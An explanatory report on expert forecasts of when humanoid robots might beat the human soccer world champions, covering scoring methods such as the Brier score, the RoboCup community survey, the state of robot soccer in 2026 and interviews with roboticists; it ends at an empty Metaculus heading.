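# Expert timelines for robot capabilities: robot soccer, disagreement and accuracy beyond five years

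## What an expert timeline says and how it is scored

An expert timeline is a specialist's statement of when some capability will exist. Robot soccer is an unusually clear case because the organisers of RoboCup, a long-running robotics competition, aim to have humanoid robots beat the human world champions by 2050. The people who build such robots disagree about whether this will happen. Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, asked 39 members of the RoboCup community when humans and robots would first play a full match. The answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, and one respondent wrote 9999. Asked about the result of a match in 2050, 27 expected the humans to win, eight expected the robots to win and four expected a draw. At most a few of the dates can turn out right, and what a reader can learn from any of them depends on what kind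 of statement it is and whether anybody could later check it.

### Three forms of a timeline

The simplest timeline is a single date, such as 2040, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A forecaster who writes 2040 may mean the year by which success has a 50% chance, the most likely single year, or the year by which success is nearly certain, and these can be decades apart. The RoboCup questionnaire asked for a year without specifying a probability, so each respondent had to decide what it meant.

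A distribution over dates removes the ambiguity by giving, for every future year, the probability that the milestone (the event in question) will have happened by then. Plotted as a curve, this probability can rise or stay level but never fall. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had to remind their forecasters in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that anyone who sees a 10% chance within five years must see at least a 10% chance within ten. The curve need not reach 100%, and for whoever wrote 9999 it presumably stays close to zero.

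The remaining form, a probability by a fixed date, is one point on that curve.

An invented forecaster shows how the distribution yields the other two. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she gives robots a 2% chance of beating the champions in each coming year, provided they have not done so already. The chance that they succeed at least once within T years is then

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^T

By the end of 2050, 24 years on, this comes to about 38%. Her curve passes 25% in 2041, 50% in 2061 and 75% in 2095. She could therefore tell one journalist "2061" and another "38% by 2050" without changing her mind, although the first answer sounds like a dismissal of the RoboCup goal and the second like a fair chance. (The constant 2% keeps the arithmetic easy. A real forecaster would probably expect the yearly chance to change as robots improve.)

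A single point is not enough to recover a forecaster's whole curve. A forecaster who says only "38% by 2050" may hold a curve that reaches 50% in 2055, or one that never gets there. The larger surveys therefore collect several points from each person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked some machine-learning researchers for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked others for its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. In a later survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) again collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Both ways of asking sample the same curve, so the answers should agree, but they did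 not. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than its content.

Two timelines can be compared only at the same probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, three groups forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median date for a 50% chance was the end of 2032 among experts, the end of 2031 among the public, and the end of 2033 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects). The median date for a 5% chance was the end of 2027 in all three groups.

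### Horizon, median, quartiles and spread

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2050 has a horizon of 24 years. This report calls forecasts with horizons of up to five years short-range and all others long-range. This cutoff is a convention, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has examined the record of such forecasts, uses ten years instead.

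The median of a set of dates is the middle one when they are listed in order. The quartiles mark off the earliest and latest quarters, so half of the answers lie between them. The distance between the quartiles is the usual measure of spread, or how far apart different experts' forecasts are. It is a better measure than the full range, which a single extreme answer can stretch by decades or, in the case of 9999, by millennia.

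Medians and quartiles also describe one person's curve. The invented forecaster above has a median of 2061 and quartiles of 2041 and 2095, and those quartiles express her own uncertainty. Published intervals often mix such uncertainty with disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert is certain of 2035 and another is certain of 2075, while two other experts each give even odds to those years. Both pairs have the same average curve, although the first two experts disagree completely and the second two agree. The 25–75% intervals that Grace and colleagues printed for their milestones in 2017 come from an average curve like this, so they do not directly measure how far the respondents differed. A confidence interval around the average is different because it narrows as more people answer, whether or not they agree. Grace and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that their narrower band reflected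 a larger sample and not a convergence of views.

### The Brier score

A forecast that gives only a date can be checked only roughly. If someone predicts 2040 and the year passes without a match, the forecast was wrong, but nobody can say by how many years until the match takes place. A probability by a fixed date is easier to score if the event is defined precisely enough, but many forecasters did not do this. For example, Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

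The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(f − x)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A few writers reverse the sign, so higher is better.

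The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who states f can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed an event had a 60% chance would do best, on average, by stating 100%.

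Suppose one forecaster gives a robot win by 2050 a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If the robots win, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If they do not, the scores are 0.04 and 0.36. Lower scores are better, so we know in advance that the second forecaster will do better if the robots win and the first will do better if they do not.

The 2050 match happens only once, so its result cannot show who was the better forecaster. Even if 20% was exactly right, robots would still win one time in five, and the forecaster who gave that probability would then score much worse than the other. Over many similar questions, the difference would show, because that forecaster would average 0.16 and the other 0.32.

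Even 100 questions may not be enough to show which of two forecasters is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compared a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points with a hypothetical one who knows the true probabilities, for events with roughly even odds. The weaker forecaster has a 16% chance of the better score after 100 questions and about a 2% chance after 400. MacKay had won his mathematics department's contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, and he applied similar reasoning to that result. His winning margin was 0.002, but a convincing one would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

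Simulations also show that a less accurate forecaster can outscore a better one. In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, the least accurate of the simulated forecasters beat a perfect one in about 8% of tournaments with 50 questions, and a forecaster with half as much random error did so in about 24%. The problem is worse when there are many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that the winner of such a tournament need not be one of the most accurate.

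Both the arithmetic and the simulations assume that the questions are independent, but robot milestones hardly are. Better batteries or a breakthrough in walking would bring many of them forward together, so a hundred robot forecasts may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. If a forecaster gives a full distribution, part of it can be scored early. The invented forecaster's curve, for example, is at about 8% for the end of 2030, and that figure can be scored then. But most forecasters will give a low probability for so early a date, so the result will do little to separate them.

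### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Where there are many forecasts, the Brier score can be split into parts that show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which someone gave 20%, about a fifth should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The base rate is how often events of the given kind happen at all. With b for the base rate,

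Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so an error of 0.01 means a typical gap of about ten percentage points, and 0.04 means about twenty. The discrimination term measures how far the observed frequencies in a forecaster's groups of events differ from the base rate.

In a hypothetical set of 100 robot milestones, 20 are reached by the deadline. Forecaster A knows only the base rate. Forecasters B and C pick out the same 20 milestones as promising, and 16 of these are reached, compared with four of the other 80.

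| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 80% for the promising 20, 5% for the rest | 0 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| C | 100% for the promising 20, 40% for the rest | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

C sorts the milestones just as well as B but scores worse than A, who cannot tell them apart. An expert may have a good understanding of which robot skills will come first but still predict their dates poorly, because all of the expert's probabilities are too high.

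Forecaster A also shows why a Brier score means little by itself. Where it rains on half of all days, forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25. MacKay points out that where it rains on one day in ten, forecasting 10% every day scores 0.09 and takes no more skill. A fair test compares experts with the base rate on the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues did this but noted that their base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage, because it used frequencies nobody could have known when the experts answered.

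The choice of base rate can also be contentious. In the same study, on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, the researchers could have lowered the rate by adding countries like Iceland and Fiji to the list. The 2050 match has no series of earlier cases to count, so its base rate has to come from a wider class, perhaps engineering goals with target dates or earlier contests between machines and human champions. Those classes may well give different rates.

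### Delphi surveys and the kinds of expert

In most expert surveys, each person answers once. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a statistical summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider it. The spread of answers usually shrinks, as Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, from trials at the RAND research institute. This may be because people learn from one another's reasons, or because they simply drift towards the group. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. At the least, close agreement in a final Delphi round is weaker evidence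 than the same agreement among people who never saw each other's answers.

The word "expert" covers different kinds of people. Some build the technology, such as the RoboCup respondents, who averaged more than nine years in the competition, although 17 of the 39 were students. Builders know the hardware and its failures at first hand, but they also have a stake in the project. Tetlock and colleagues raise the general worry that specialists have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of their subject. There is less reason to suspect this of the RoboCup respondents, since most of them expected the humans to win in 2050.

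Researchers in nearby fields make up a much larger pool. The 2,778 respondents whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had all recently published at leading AI venues, but most of them may never have worked on a walking robot. The survey's report describes them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Experienced generalist forecasters have a record of scored predictions but often no technical background in the subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the views of specialists, superforecasters and the general public separately, so their answers to identical questions can be compared.

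Even within one study, the label "expert" can rest on little evidence. In 1988, Tetlock and colleagues identified experts with a single true-or-false question about whether participants had spent a good portion of their careers studying nuclear weapons or their spread. Four of the 13 participants said yes and were classed as experts.

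## What would count as robots beating humans at soccer

Experts who give different dates for a robot victory do not necessarily disagree, because they may have different matches in mind. One may be imagining a five-a-side game in a sports hall, and another a ninety-minute match against the world champions. The goal set by RoboCup is the obvious candidate for a shared definition.

### The goal and its conditions

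Hiroaki Kitano and colleagues launched RoboCup in Japan in the 1990s. The first competition took place in Nagoya in 1997 with 40 teams, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. This was a little more than three months after the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. RoboCup's *Objective* still has the original wording of the goal, which is that by the middle of the 21st century "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer ..." against "the winner of the most recent World Cup", under the official rules of FIFA, the sport's world governing body.

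Full autonomy means that nobody steers the robots during play. Humanoid form excludes wheels. Under FIFA's rules, the match has eleven players a side, a full-size pitch and two 45-minute halves. The last condition excludes amateurs and retired stars, but it is not entirely clear who the opponents would be. If the men's tournament keeps its four-year cycle, there will be a World Cup in 2050, and a match that spring would be against the 2046 winners. It is also unclear whether the condition refers to the men's or the women's World Cup.

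Later versions of the goal are looser. In 2006, RoboCup's humanoid league website called for robots that "can win" by 2050 and left out FIFA's rules. The *RoboCup* page of IEEE RAS, an international society of robotics engineers, describes the mission as a team "capable of winning" and doesn't mention humanoid form or autonomy. People could judge a team capable of winning from its other results, without the actual match that the original goal requires. In an AIhub interview, *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi described the goal as playing against the World Cup winners, which a team could do even if it lost badly.

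### Why a goal with a date is not a forecast

RoboCup's target is a goal to work towards rather than a forecast of what is likely. Its founders chose it for its difficulty. They admitted that it might sound "overly ambitious", but argued that such a project should aim high enough to need a series of technical breakthroughs. Their model was the Apollo programme, whose technologies they considered more valuable than the moon landing itself. A goal chosen for this reason can lead to useful technology even if nobody ever reaches it.

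The goal also has no probability attached, so nobody can give it a Brier score. If robots have not won by the end of 2050, RoboCup will have missed its target, but this will not show that its members were bad forecasters. People can work towards the goal for years and still expect the humans to win, as most RoboCup members in the survey described earlier did.

To support their timeline, the founders wrote that it took 50 years to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to Apollo and 50 from the digital computer to Deep Blue, and that a humanoid soccer player would need about as long. But the Wrights flew in 1903 and astronauts first landed on the moon in 1969, 66 years later. Sixty-six years from 1997 would be 2063. Both examples are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often such projects fail. The comparison makes a timeline of several decades plausible, but it gives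 little reason to prefer 2050 to 2040 or 2070.

### What the wording leaves open

Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) begin *The human in the loop* by asking how anyone would know that robots had become better than people at soccer, a question they find harder than it looks. In chess and Go, the computer could choose its moves by any means, and if it won, it was the better player. Soccer also tests the body, and FIFA's rules don't limit a player's size or shape. Nobody would be impressed by a robot goalkeeper as large as the goal, or by a robot that could score from anywhere with a built-in cannon.

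The word "humanoid" excludes the crudest of these machines only if someone defines it. RoboCup's organisers did so for the 2026 season in *Newsletter #1*. A player must have a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Its legs must make up 35% to 70% of its height, its arm span must be 80% to 120% of its height, and its body mass index must be between 5 and 30. FIFA has no such rules for human players. The humanoid league's technical committee called changes to FIFA's rules "inevitable", at least to limit the robots' size, in a footnote to the league's draft plan, RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022). Nobody has yet written the amended rules that the match will need.

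Speed and strength are the most obvious things to limit. Rossi and colleagues recount that Peter Stone and two co-authors proposed in 2010 that robots should not be too fast, too strong or too precise to pass as human-like, and that teammates should differ in ability as human players do. But it is not clear what the speed limit should be. Usain Bolt reached 44.72 km/h, and a limit at that speed would allow all eleven robots to run that fast for ninety minutes. A limit at the speed of an average professional would remove much of the advantage engineers might hope to build.

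Sensors raise the same problem. RoboCup's humanoid players may use ordinary cameras, microphones and touch sensors, but not lidar (which measures distance with laser light), all-round cameras or ultra-wideband radio ranging. These bans make the task much harder because the robots have no direct measure of depth. Most of them estimate an object's distance by assuming that it stands on the ground, and Rossi and colleagues point out that this fails when the ball is in the air.

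Human players shout and point, whereas robots can send each other data by radio. RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) allows each team 12,000 messages per game, of up to 512 bytes each. Stone and his co-authors would allow only sounds that people can hear. That still leaves open whether robots may use audible signals that mean nothing to their opponents. Rossi and colleagues expect people to be less willing to trust and play with robots that do. Other open questions are whether one program may control all eleven players and how much a coach may tell them during the game.

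Weight and physical contact matter most to the people on the pitch. Rossi and colleagues work through a collision with a robot from the Middle Size League, in which wheeled robots play. It weighs 40 kg and moves at 4 m/s, so its momentum is 160 kg·m/s. If the collision lasts a hundredth of a second, the average force is

F = 160 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons

which is roughly the weight of 1.6 tonnes. An 80 kg humanoid at the same speed would hit twice as hard. Padding that stretched the collision to a tenth of a second would reduce the force to a tenth.

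A robot that always avoids collisions would be safe but easy to beat. When two players run for the same ball, each has to guess whether the other will pull out, and a human who knows the robot must pull out will get the ball every time. Rossi and colleagues cite evidence that drivers already behave more recklessly around self-driving cars for this reason. They suggest letting the robot weigh the risk of harm against the benefit of a challenge, as people do, but they doubt design alone can solve the problem. The human players may have to accept some risk of injury. How much risk they accept will affect the result, so a forecaster has to guess the safety rules as well as the state of robotics.

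The champions would also have to agree to play, and to send their best players. Suppose a forecaster gives the robots a 60% chance of winning a fair match in 2050, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the match takes place. Her probability for the RoboCup goal is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A colleague who has the same opinion of the robots but assumes the match will take place would say 60%.

Resolution criteria for the 2050 match would have to settle all of this in advance, along with whether a win on penalties after a draw counts and whether one win is enough if the champions then win a rematch. Under RoboCup's wording, the robots need to win only "a soccer game", so a single lucky victory would count.

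### A ladder of milestones

Several easier events lie between today's robot games and a win over the champions, and each has its own timeline.

| Milestone | What it adds | What a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a penalty shootout against people | Kicking and saving under pressure | Size of the goal, quality of the human goalkeeper |
| Winning a small-sided game against amateurs | Running, passing, contact with people | Who counts as an amateur, length of the game, contact rules |
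| Playing a full match against professionals | Eleven players, a full pitch, 90 minutes | Whether taking part is enough, or the robots must win |
| Beating the world champions | The strongest human opposition | Everything above, and whether the champions field their best team |

A penalty shootout needs no teamwork and hardly any running. The humanoid league began with shootouts and technical challenges, and moved towards proper games from 2006. The largest goal planned for RoboCup 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, measured 2.4 by 1.8 metres, apart from one for a larger field that the organisers thought they were unlikely to use. A regulation goal measures 7.32 by 2.44 metres, about four times the area, so a robot goalkeeper would have far more to defend.

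If reaching one milestone means reaching another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. The world champions are professionals, so anyone who gives robots a 38% chance of beating them by 2050 must give at least a 38% chance that robots will have played a full match against professionals by then. A respondent to the RoboCup questionnaire could reasonably name an early year for the first full match and still expect the robots to lose in 2050.

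In RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014), the league's technical committee planned a 30-metre field, teams of up to six and 25-minute halves for 2025. Robots were to play amateurs on a 50-metre field from 2030, junior champions from 2035, and human teams under full FIFA conditions from 2040. The technical challenges for 2030 included outrunning the president of RoboCup, and by 2040 the robots were to outrun an Olympic champion.

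Critics within the league objected that research advances through breakthroughs, not on a schedule. The plan to end the class for the smallest robots in 2020 had become unrealistic because that class still attracted more teams than the other two combined. The committee therefore proposed a roadmap based on conditions instead of years. Before the field grows, robots from at least three teams should be able to cross the current field in 20 seconds and kick the ball across half of it. For the last step, to eleven a side on a pitch of 105 by 70 metres, this means a speed above 3.25 m/s and a kick of more than 32.5 metres. This is a sensible way to run a competition, but it removed the dates that outsiders could have checked.

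### Where robot soccer stands in 2026

In July 2025 RoboCup (2025) decided to concentrate its soccer competitions on humanoids. It merged the Standard Platform League, where every team used the same small robot, with the class for child-sized humanoids. The leagues for wheeled and simulated robots will have their last international competition in 2027. Rossi told AIhub that the 2050 goal had not changed but the path towards it would have to change. She pointed to rapid progress in robot hardware and large language models over the previous year.

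The new Humanoid Soccer League held its first tournament in Incheon from 30 June to 6 July 2026. The organisers had set out its three divisions in RoboCup's *Newsletter #2*, each with a smaller and a larger team size.

| Division | Weight and height limits | Field in metres | Maximum players a side | Winner in Incheon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 kg, 110 cm | 9 × 6 | 4 or 7 | Invic (Wuhan) |
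| Middle | 25 kg, 125 cm | 9 × 6 to 14 × 9 | 3 or 5 | B-Human (Bremen) |
| Large | 80 kg, 190 cm | 14 × 9 to 22 × 14 | 3 or 5 | Hephaestus (Tsinghua) |

AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) lists the top three teams in each division. Tsinghua University (2026) reports that its team won the Large Division final 6–2, after a first half that ended 1–1. According to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), which the Bremen team published with its software, the organisers had warned in January that they were unlikely to use the largest field, and most matches were three against three. The division's height limit is 190 cm, but UT Austin (2026), whose team came fourth, describes its players as less than four feet (122 cm) tall.

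The robots played without human control and coped much better with falls than their predecessors. As recently as 2024, Rossi and colleagues wrote that human-sized robots needed a handler walking behind to catch them. By the 2025 competition the organisers no longer assigned a handler to each robot, and in 2026 a robot that could not get up by itself received a penalty. B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

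The robots' decisions were less reliable. UT Austin (2026) describes, in its account of the tournament, a robot that kept trying to pass a free kick to a teammate when it had none on the field. The team's strikers took so long to line up a shot that defenders could get in the way. The field was larger than the team's home field, and the robots had trouble working out where they were and finding the ball.

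All three winning teams used robots from Booster Robotics, a company in Beijing. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that 38 of the 59 teams in the humanoid league used Booster robots. DFKI, the German research centre behind B-Human, explains in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) that all 16 teams in the Middle Division used the same model, so a Booster robot was certain to win there. This makes the sweep less remarkable. B-Human still averaged 9.2 goals a game and conceded 0.4, which must be due largely to software, since its opponents had the same robot. Cheap, good robots have also brought in more competitors. UT Austin counted 22 teams in its division, up from four the year before.

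On 5 July, B-Human beat Leipzig's HTWK Robots 4–0 in the first match between humanoid teams of eleven. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it a full match, but DFKI reports that it lasted only one half. Both teams came from the division with a height limit of 125 cm. The match posed new coordination problems, because B-Human's usual method of assigning positions was too slow for ten outfield players and the team had to write another.

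Matches against people have been rarer and less formal. Each year the winners of the Middle Size League play a team of RoboCup trustees. The wheeled robots scored their first goal in 2014 and have scored several since, but the humans had won every match as of the 2024 paper by Rossi and colleagues. At RoboCup 2025 a human team also played the winning humanoids. Rossi, a computer science professor who played for the human team, told AIhub that the people "naturally" won, although the robots were surprisingly fast. She gave no score, so her account doesn't show how close the match was, and professional players would be much stronger opponents.

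Cheng Hao, founder of the manufacturer, Booster, put the robots of June 2025 at the level of five- to six-year-old children (Asia Business Daily, *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*). He has an interest in how the robots are rated, and nobody appears to have tested his comparison in a match. Cheng also told the Taipei Times (2025) that robots would have to be completely safe before they played people, and suggested starting with games in which winning does not matter.

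### The remaining distance in numbers

Cheng gave a top speed of 1 m/s for the robots of 2025. At that speed, a player would take 105 seconds to run the length of a 105-metre pitch. Bolt's top speed was about 12.4 m/s. The 3.25 m/s in RoboCup's roadmap is still a gentle run for an adult, so it would make a full-size match possible but not competitive. Other humanoids are much faster. Rossi and colleagues gave 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) as the record for motor-driven humanoids, but The Next Web reports that humanoids have since beaten a human record over a half-marathon, which takes an average of more than 20 km/h (about 5.6 m/s). A road race does not require a robot to turn sharply, stop, kick or withstand a push, so it is uncertain how fast these humanoids would be on a soccer pitch.

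Robots will have to play on a much larger pitch. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, held after Incheon, teams played on fields of 22 by 14 metres, which DFKI describes as significantly larger than those of earlier RoboCup tournaments. RoboCup's planned full-size pitch has about 24 times that area. Each player would have 334 square metres in a full match, compared with 21 when teams of three play on a 14 by 9 metre field. A robot would also have to find the ball from sometimes 100 metres away or more, using a camera and a computer light enough to carry.

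The Beijing matches had two 15-minute halves, a third of the playing time of a human match. RoboCup's roadmap would lengthen the halves in steps from 15 to 45 minutes, but only once robots could play for long enough without a handler stepping in. For the last step, they would have to average more than 15 minutes without intervention.

That roadmap's measurements do not include battery life, though its authors expected longer halves to push teams towards robots that use less energy. A 15-minute half shows only that a robot can last 15 minutes, because a team could change the batteries at half-time. If robots could last no longer than that, a team of eleven would have to replace every player twice in each 45-minute half, or make 44 replacements in a match, while top-level human teams usually get five substitutions.

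## When experts expect robots to win at soccer

How quickly robots will close this gap is a matter of judgement. The RoboCup survey described at the start is the most systematic record of robot builders' views, and most of its respondents expected the humans to win in 2050.

### The survey of the RoboCup community

Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues surveyed RoboCup members about the state of the art and the main challenges for the next decade and for the 2050 match. They contacted people with different backgrounds and levels of experience, from students to professors, and received 39 responses. This is a small group (59 teams entered the humanoid league alone in 2026), and people who care about the 2050 match may have been more likely to reply. The results show what some well-informed builders think, but they are only a rough guide to the views of the wider community.

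The paper appeared in October 2023, but the answers are probably older. The three researchers describe 2040 as only two decades after they conducted the survey, which points to about 2020. They were already working on the 2050 match by then. In September 2020, Rossi (2020) used *Call for Participation* to invite colleagues to help write what became *The human in the loop*. In that paper, which a journal received in January 2023 and published in 2024, Rossi and colleagues call the survey "recent". A survey date between 2020 and 2022 would fit all of this.

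The date matters because robots have improved so much since then. In her 2020 invitation, Rossi listed the most pressing obstacles as walking on grass, recognising the ball and the field lines, locating teammates and opponents, and working out which goal to attack. The respondents probably had robots with these problems in mind, not the ones that played in Incheon in 2026.

The median answer for the first full match between humans and robots was 2040, about 20 years after the survey. Respondents may have taken that year from RoboCup, since the humanoid league's 2014 roadmap had robots playing human teams under full FIFA conditions from 2040. If so, their agreement with the roadmap is weak evidence that it is realistic.

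The range of 2025 to 2100 excludes one respondent who answered 9999 and two who gave years that had already passed, possibly because they were counting the yearly games between RoboCup trustees and wheeled robots. The earliest remaining date, 2025, has since passed without a full match.

Eight of the 39 respondents (21%) expected a robot win in 2050. The other 31 expected the robots to fall short of RoboCup's goal, with 27 expecting a human win and four a draw. With so few answers, the share of the whole community expecting a robot win could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 36%, even if the respondents had been a random sample.

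Respondents also rated research areas by importance and difficulty. Locomotion came first on both. Awareness of the surroundings, robustness and decision-making also ranked high, and safety came fifth on both. Human-robot interaction was sixth of twelve for difficulty but ninth for importance, and natural-language understanding came last for importance. Rossi and colleagues concluded that many researchers were overlooking the people their robots would play against. The low ranking of safety and interaction is surprising because 80 kg robots would run into human players during the match.

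Putting locomotion first made sense. Rossi and colleagues explain that a RoboCup humanoid needed at least 20 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements): six in each leg, three in each arm and two in the neck. They considered this far too few for a match against people, but each extra one makes a robot more expensive and harder to design and control. Electric motors were also far behind human muscles in energy, efficiency and turning force for their size. Most teams used a walking method that planned each step to keep the robot balanced, but robots using it could not run, jump or stand up.

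Some of this has changed. Robots can now stand up by themselves, and Rossi told AIhub that some of the newest commercial robots walk almost fast enough to be running. Teams can now buy a body that walks, falls and gets up, so they spend their time on software. But that body is still much slower than a professional player, so The Next Web overstated the progress when it declared in July 2026 that "the hard problem is no longer the body". If RoboCup members answered the survey again, they might well move decision-making up the list, but they probably wouldn't consider locomotion solved.

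### What named experts have said

For years, journalists have asked roboticists whether robots will win at soccer by 2050. The roboticists' answers are hard to use as forecasts because they rarely include a probability, and some only repeat RoboCup's goal.

In September 2010, The Register's *Robot footballers 'will beat Human Race first eleven by 2050'* attributed a firm prediction to Claude Sammut, a computer science professor at the University of New South Wales and an experienced RoboCup team leader. But in the passage the article quotes, Sammut wrote only that RoboCup "aims" to develop a winning team by 2050. He compared this goal to a 1968 bet by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that a computer would beat the Scottish chess champion David Levy within ten years. By Sammut's account, such programs took nearly 30 years to arrive. That comparison is a reason to doubt target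 dates, including RoboCup's, although Sammut did not draw that conclusion.

A remark from 2026 could cause the same confusion. A competitor in Incheon told Reuters that their team's "ultimate goal" was to beat the FIFA champion in 2050, according to The Next Web.

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-founder of RoboCup, was more careful in July 2014. In The New Daily's *Could robots soon beat humans in a World Cup?*, she said it was hard to predict what would happen in 2050, but added that "we are on the right path". She expressed confidence in the research but didn't say when it would succeed, so no result in 2050 could prove her wrong.

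Dan Lee, who had coached the University of Pennsylvania's RoboCup teams since 2002, said in the same article that the robots had played like five-year-olds when he began and like ten-year-olds by 2014. At that rate, they would play like 20-year-olds in 2038. But the robot maker Cheng Hao put the humanoids of 2025 at the level of five- to six-year-olds, which would mean that they had got worse since 2014. The two men probably had different leagues or skills in mind, and comparisons with children are too loose to support a timeline.

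Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors proposed limits on robot players in 2010, and he wrote about the match again in *Will Robots Triumph over World Cup Winners by 2050?* (2023), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In 2021, when he was president of RoboCup, he told the BBC for *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* that a robot win by then was "certainly plausible", but that he wouldn't bet too much on it or against it. He said that 30 years is a long time in technology, and that 20 years earlier he would not have imagined the robots of 2021. But he also said that nobody had yet built a robot that could run as quickly and easily as a person, or kick and change direction like one.

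Stone's answer could mean that he thought the chance was close to even, or that he had no firm opinion. As RoboCup's president, he had an interest in making the goal sound achievable, so his caution is more informative than the same words from a critic.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford University who studies AI, told the BBC that robots "may well" surpass people at soccer at some point, but that it was hard to say if and when. She doubted their teamwork more than their running. A chance to score can appear and vanish within a couple of seconds, and players often rely on intuition, trust and unspoken signals to take it. These are problems of awareness and decision-making, which the RoboCup respondents also ranked near the top.

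The most optimistic statement from a leading RoboCup team came during the 2026 tournament, when B-Human's spokesperson, Thomas Röfer, told the news agency AFP, "We think robots can defeat humans by 2050." He pointed to a big step forward in humanoid hardware and to a company's demonstration of a robot that kicks as hard as a person, according to the AFP report, which NDTV published as *Move Over, Lionel Messi! Robot Footballers Thrill Crowds In South Korea*. But "can" might mean likely or merely possible, and "humans" need not mean the world champions.

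Röfer knows the remaining problems first-hand, but his team also benefits from public interest in robot soccer. The team's technical report on the season, *B-Human '26* (2026), puts tracking and playing flying balls first among its future tasks. A team that can't do this can't deal with crosses, headers or lobbed shots. His robots still have much of the game to learn, though this doesn't contradict Röfer, who was talking about a date 24 years away.

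Shim In-wook, an engineering professor at Inha University, told AFP that a World Cup might have one Lionel Messi, but once engineers have built one robot Messi they can build thousands. Progress could therefore be fast once it comes, because a robot team can copy one good design instead of having to find eleven excellent players. The limits that Stone and his co-authors proposed would take away part of this advantage by requiring teammates to differ in ability.

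Robot makers have a more direct financial interest. Booster, which supplied the robots of all three winning teams in Incheon, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that a "global consensus" was forming around standard hardware (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*). Booster gains if teams settle on a standard robot, and it gave no date for robots beating people. Booster and its competitors Unitree and Fourier also sponsor RoboCup, so the organisers have some reason to speak well of commercial robots. In the AIhub interview, Rossi praised the robots' progress but gave no probability for 2050.

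Ricardo Tellez went further than any of them in *World Cup vs. RoboCup* (Tellez, 2026), asking whether the 2050 deadline had been "too conservative" and suggesting that humanoids might play an exhibition match alongside the 2030 World Cup. He wrote the article for a company that sells an online course in humanoid robotics, and the article advertises the course. He still lists serious obstacles, including slow perception, dependence on outside computers, and weaknesses in balance and reaction speed. People can check his forecast within four years, but he does not say who the robots would play, so a game between two robot teams would be enough to prove him right.

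None of these people said that the humans would probably still win in 2050, even though this was the most common answer in the survey. The more likely explanation is that journalists tend to interview leaders and spokespeople, who have little reason to tell the public that their project will miss its target. Builders may instead have changed their minds because hardware has improved so much since the survey, but Stone and Veloso spoke before most of that progress and did not predict a human win either. Interviews are therefore a poor way to learn what most builders expect.

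### Forecasts on Metaculus

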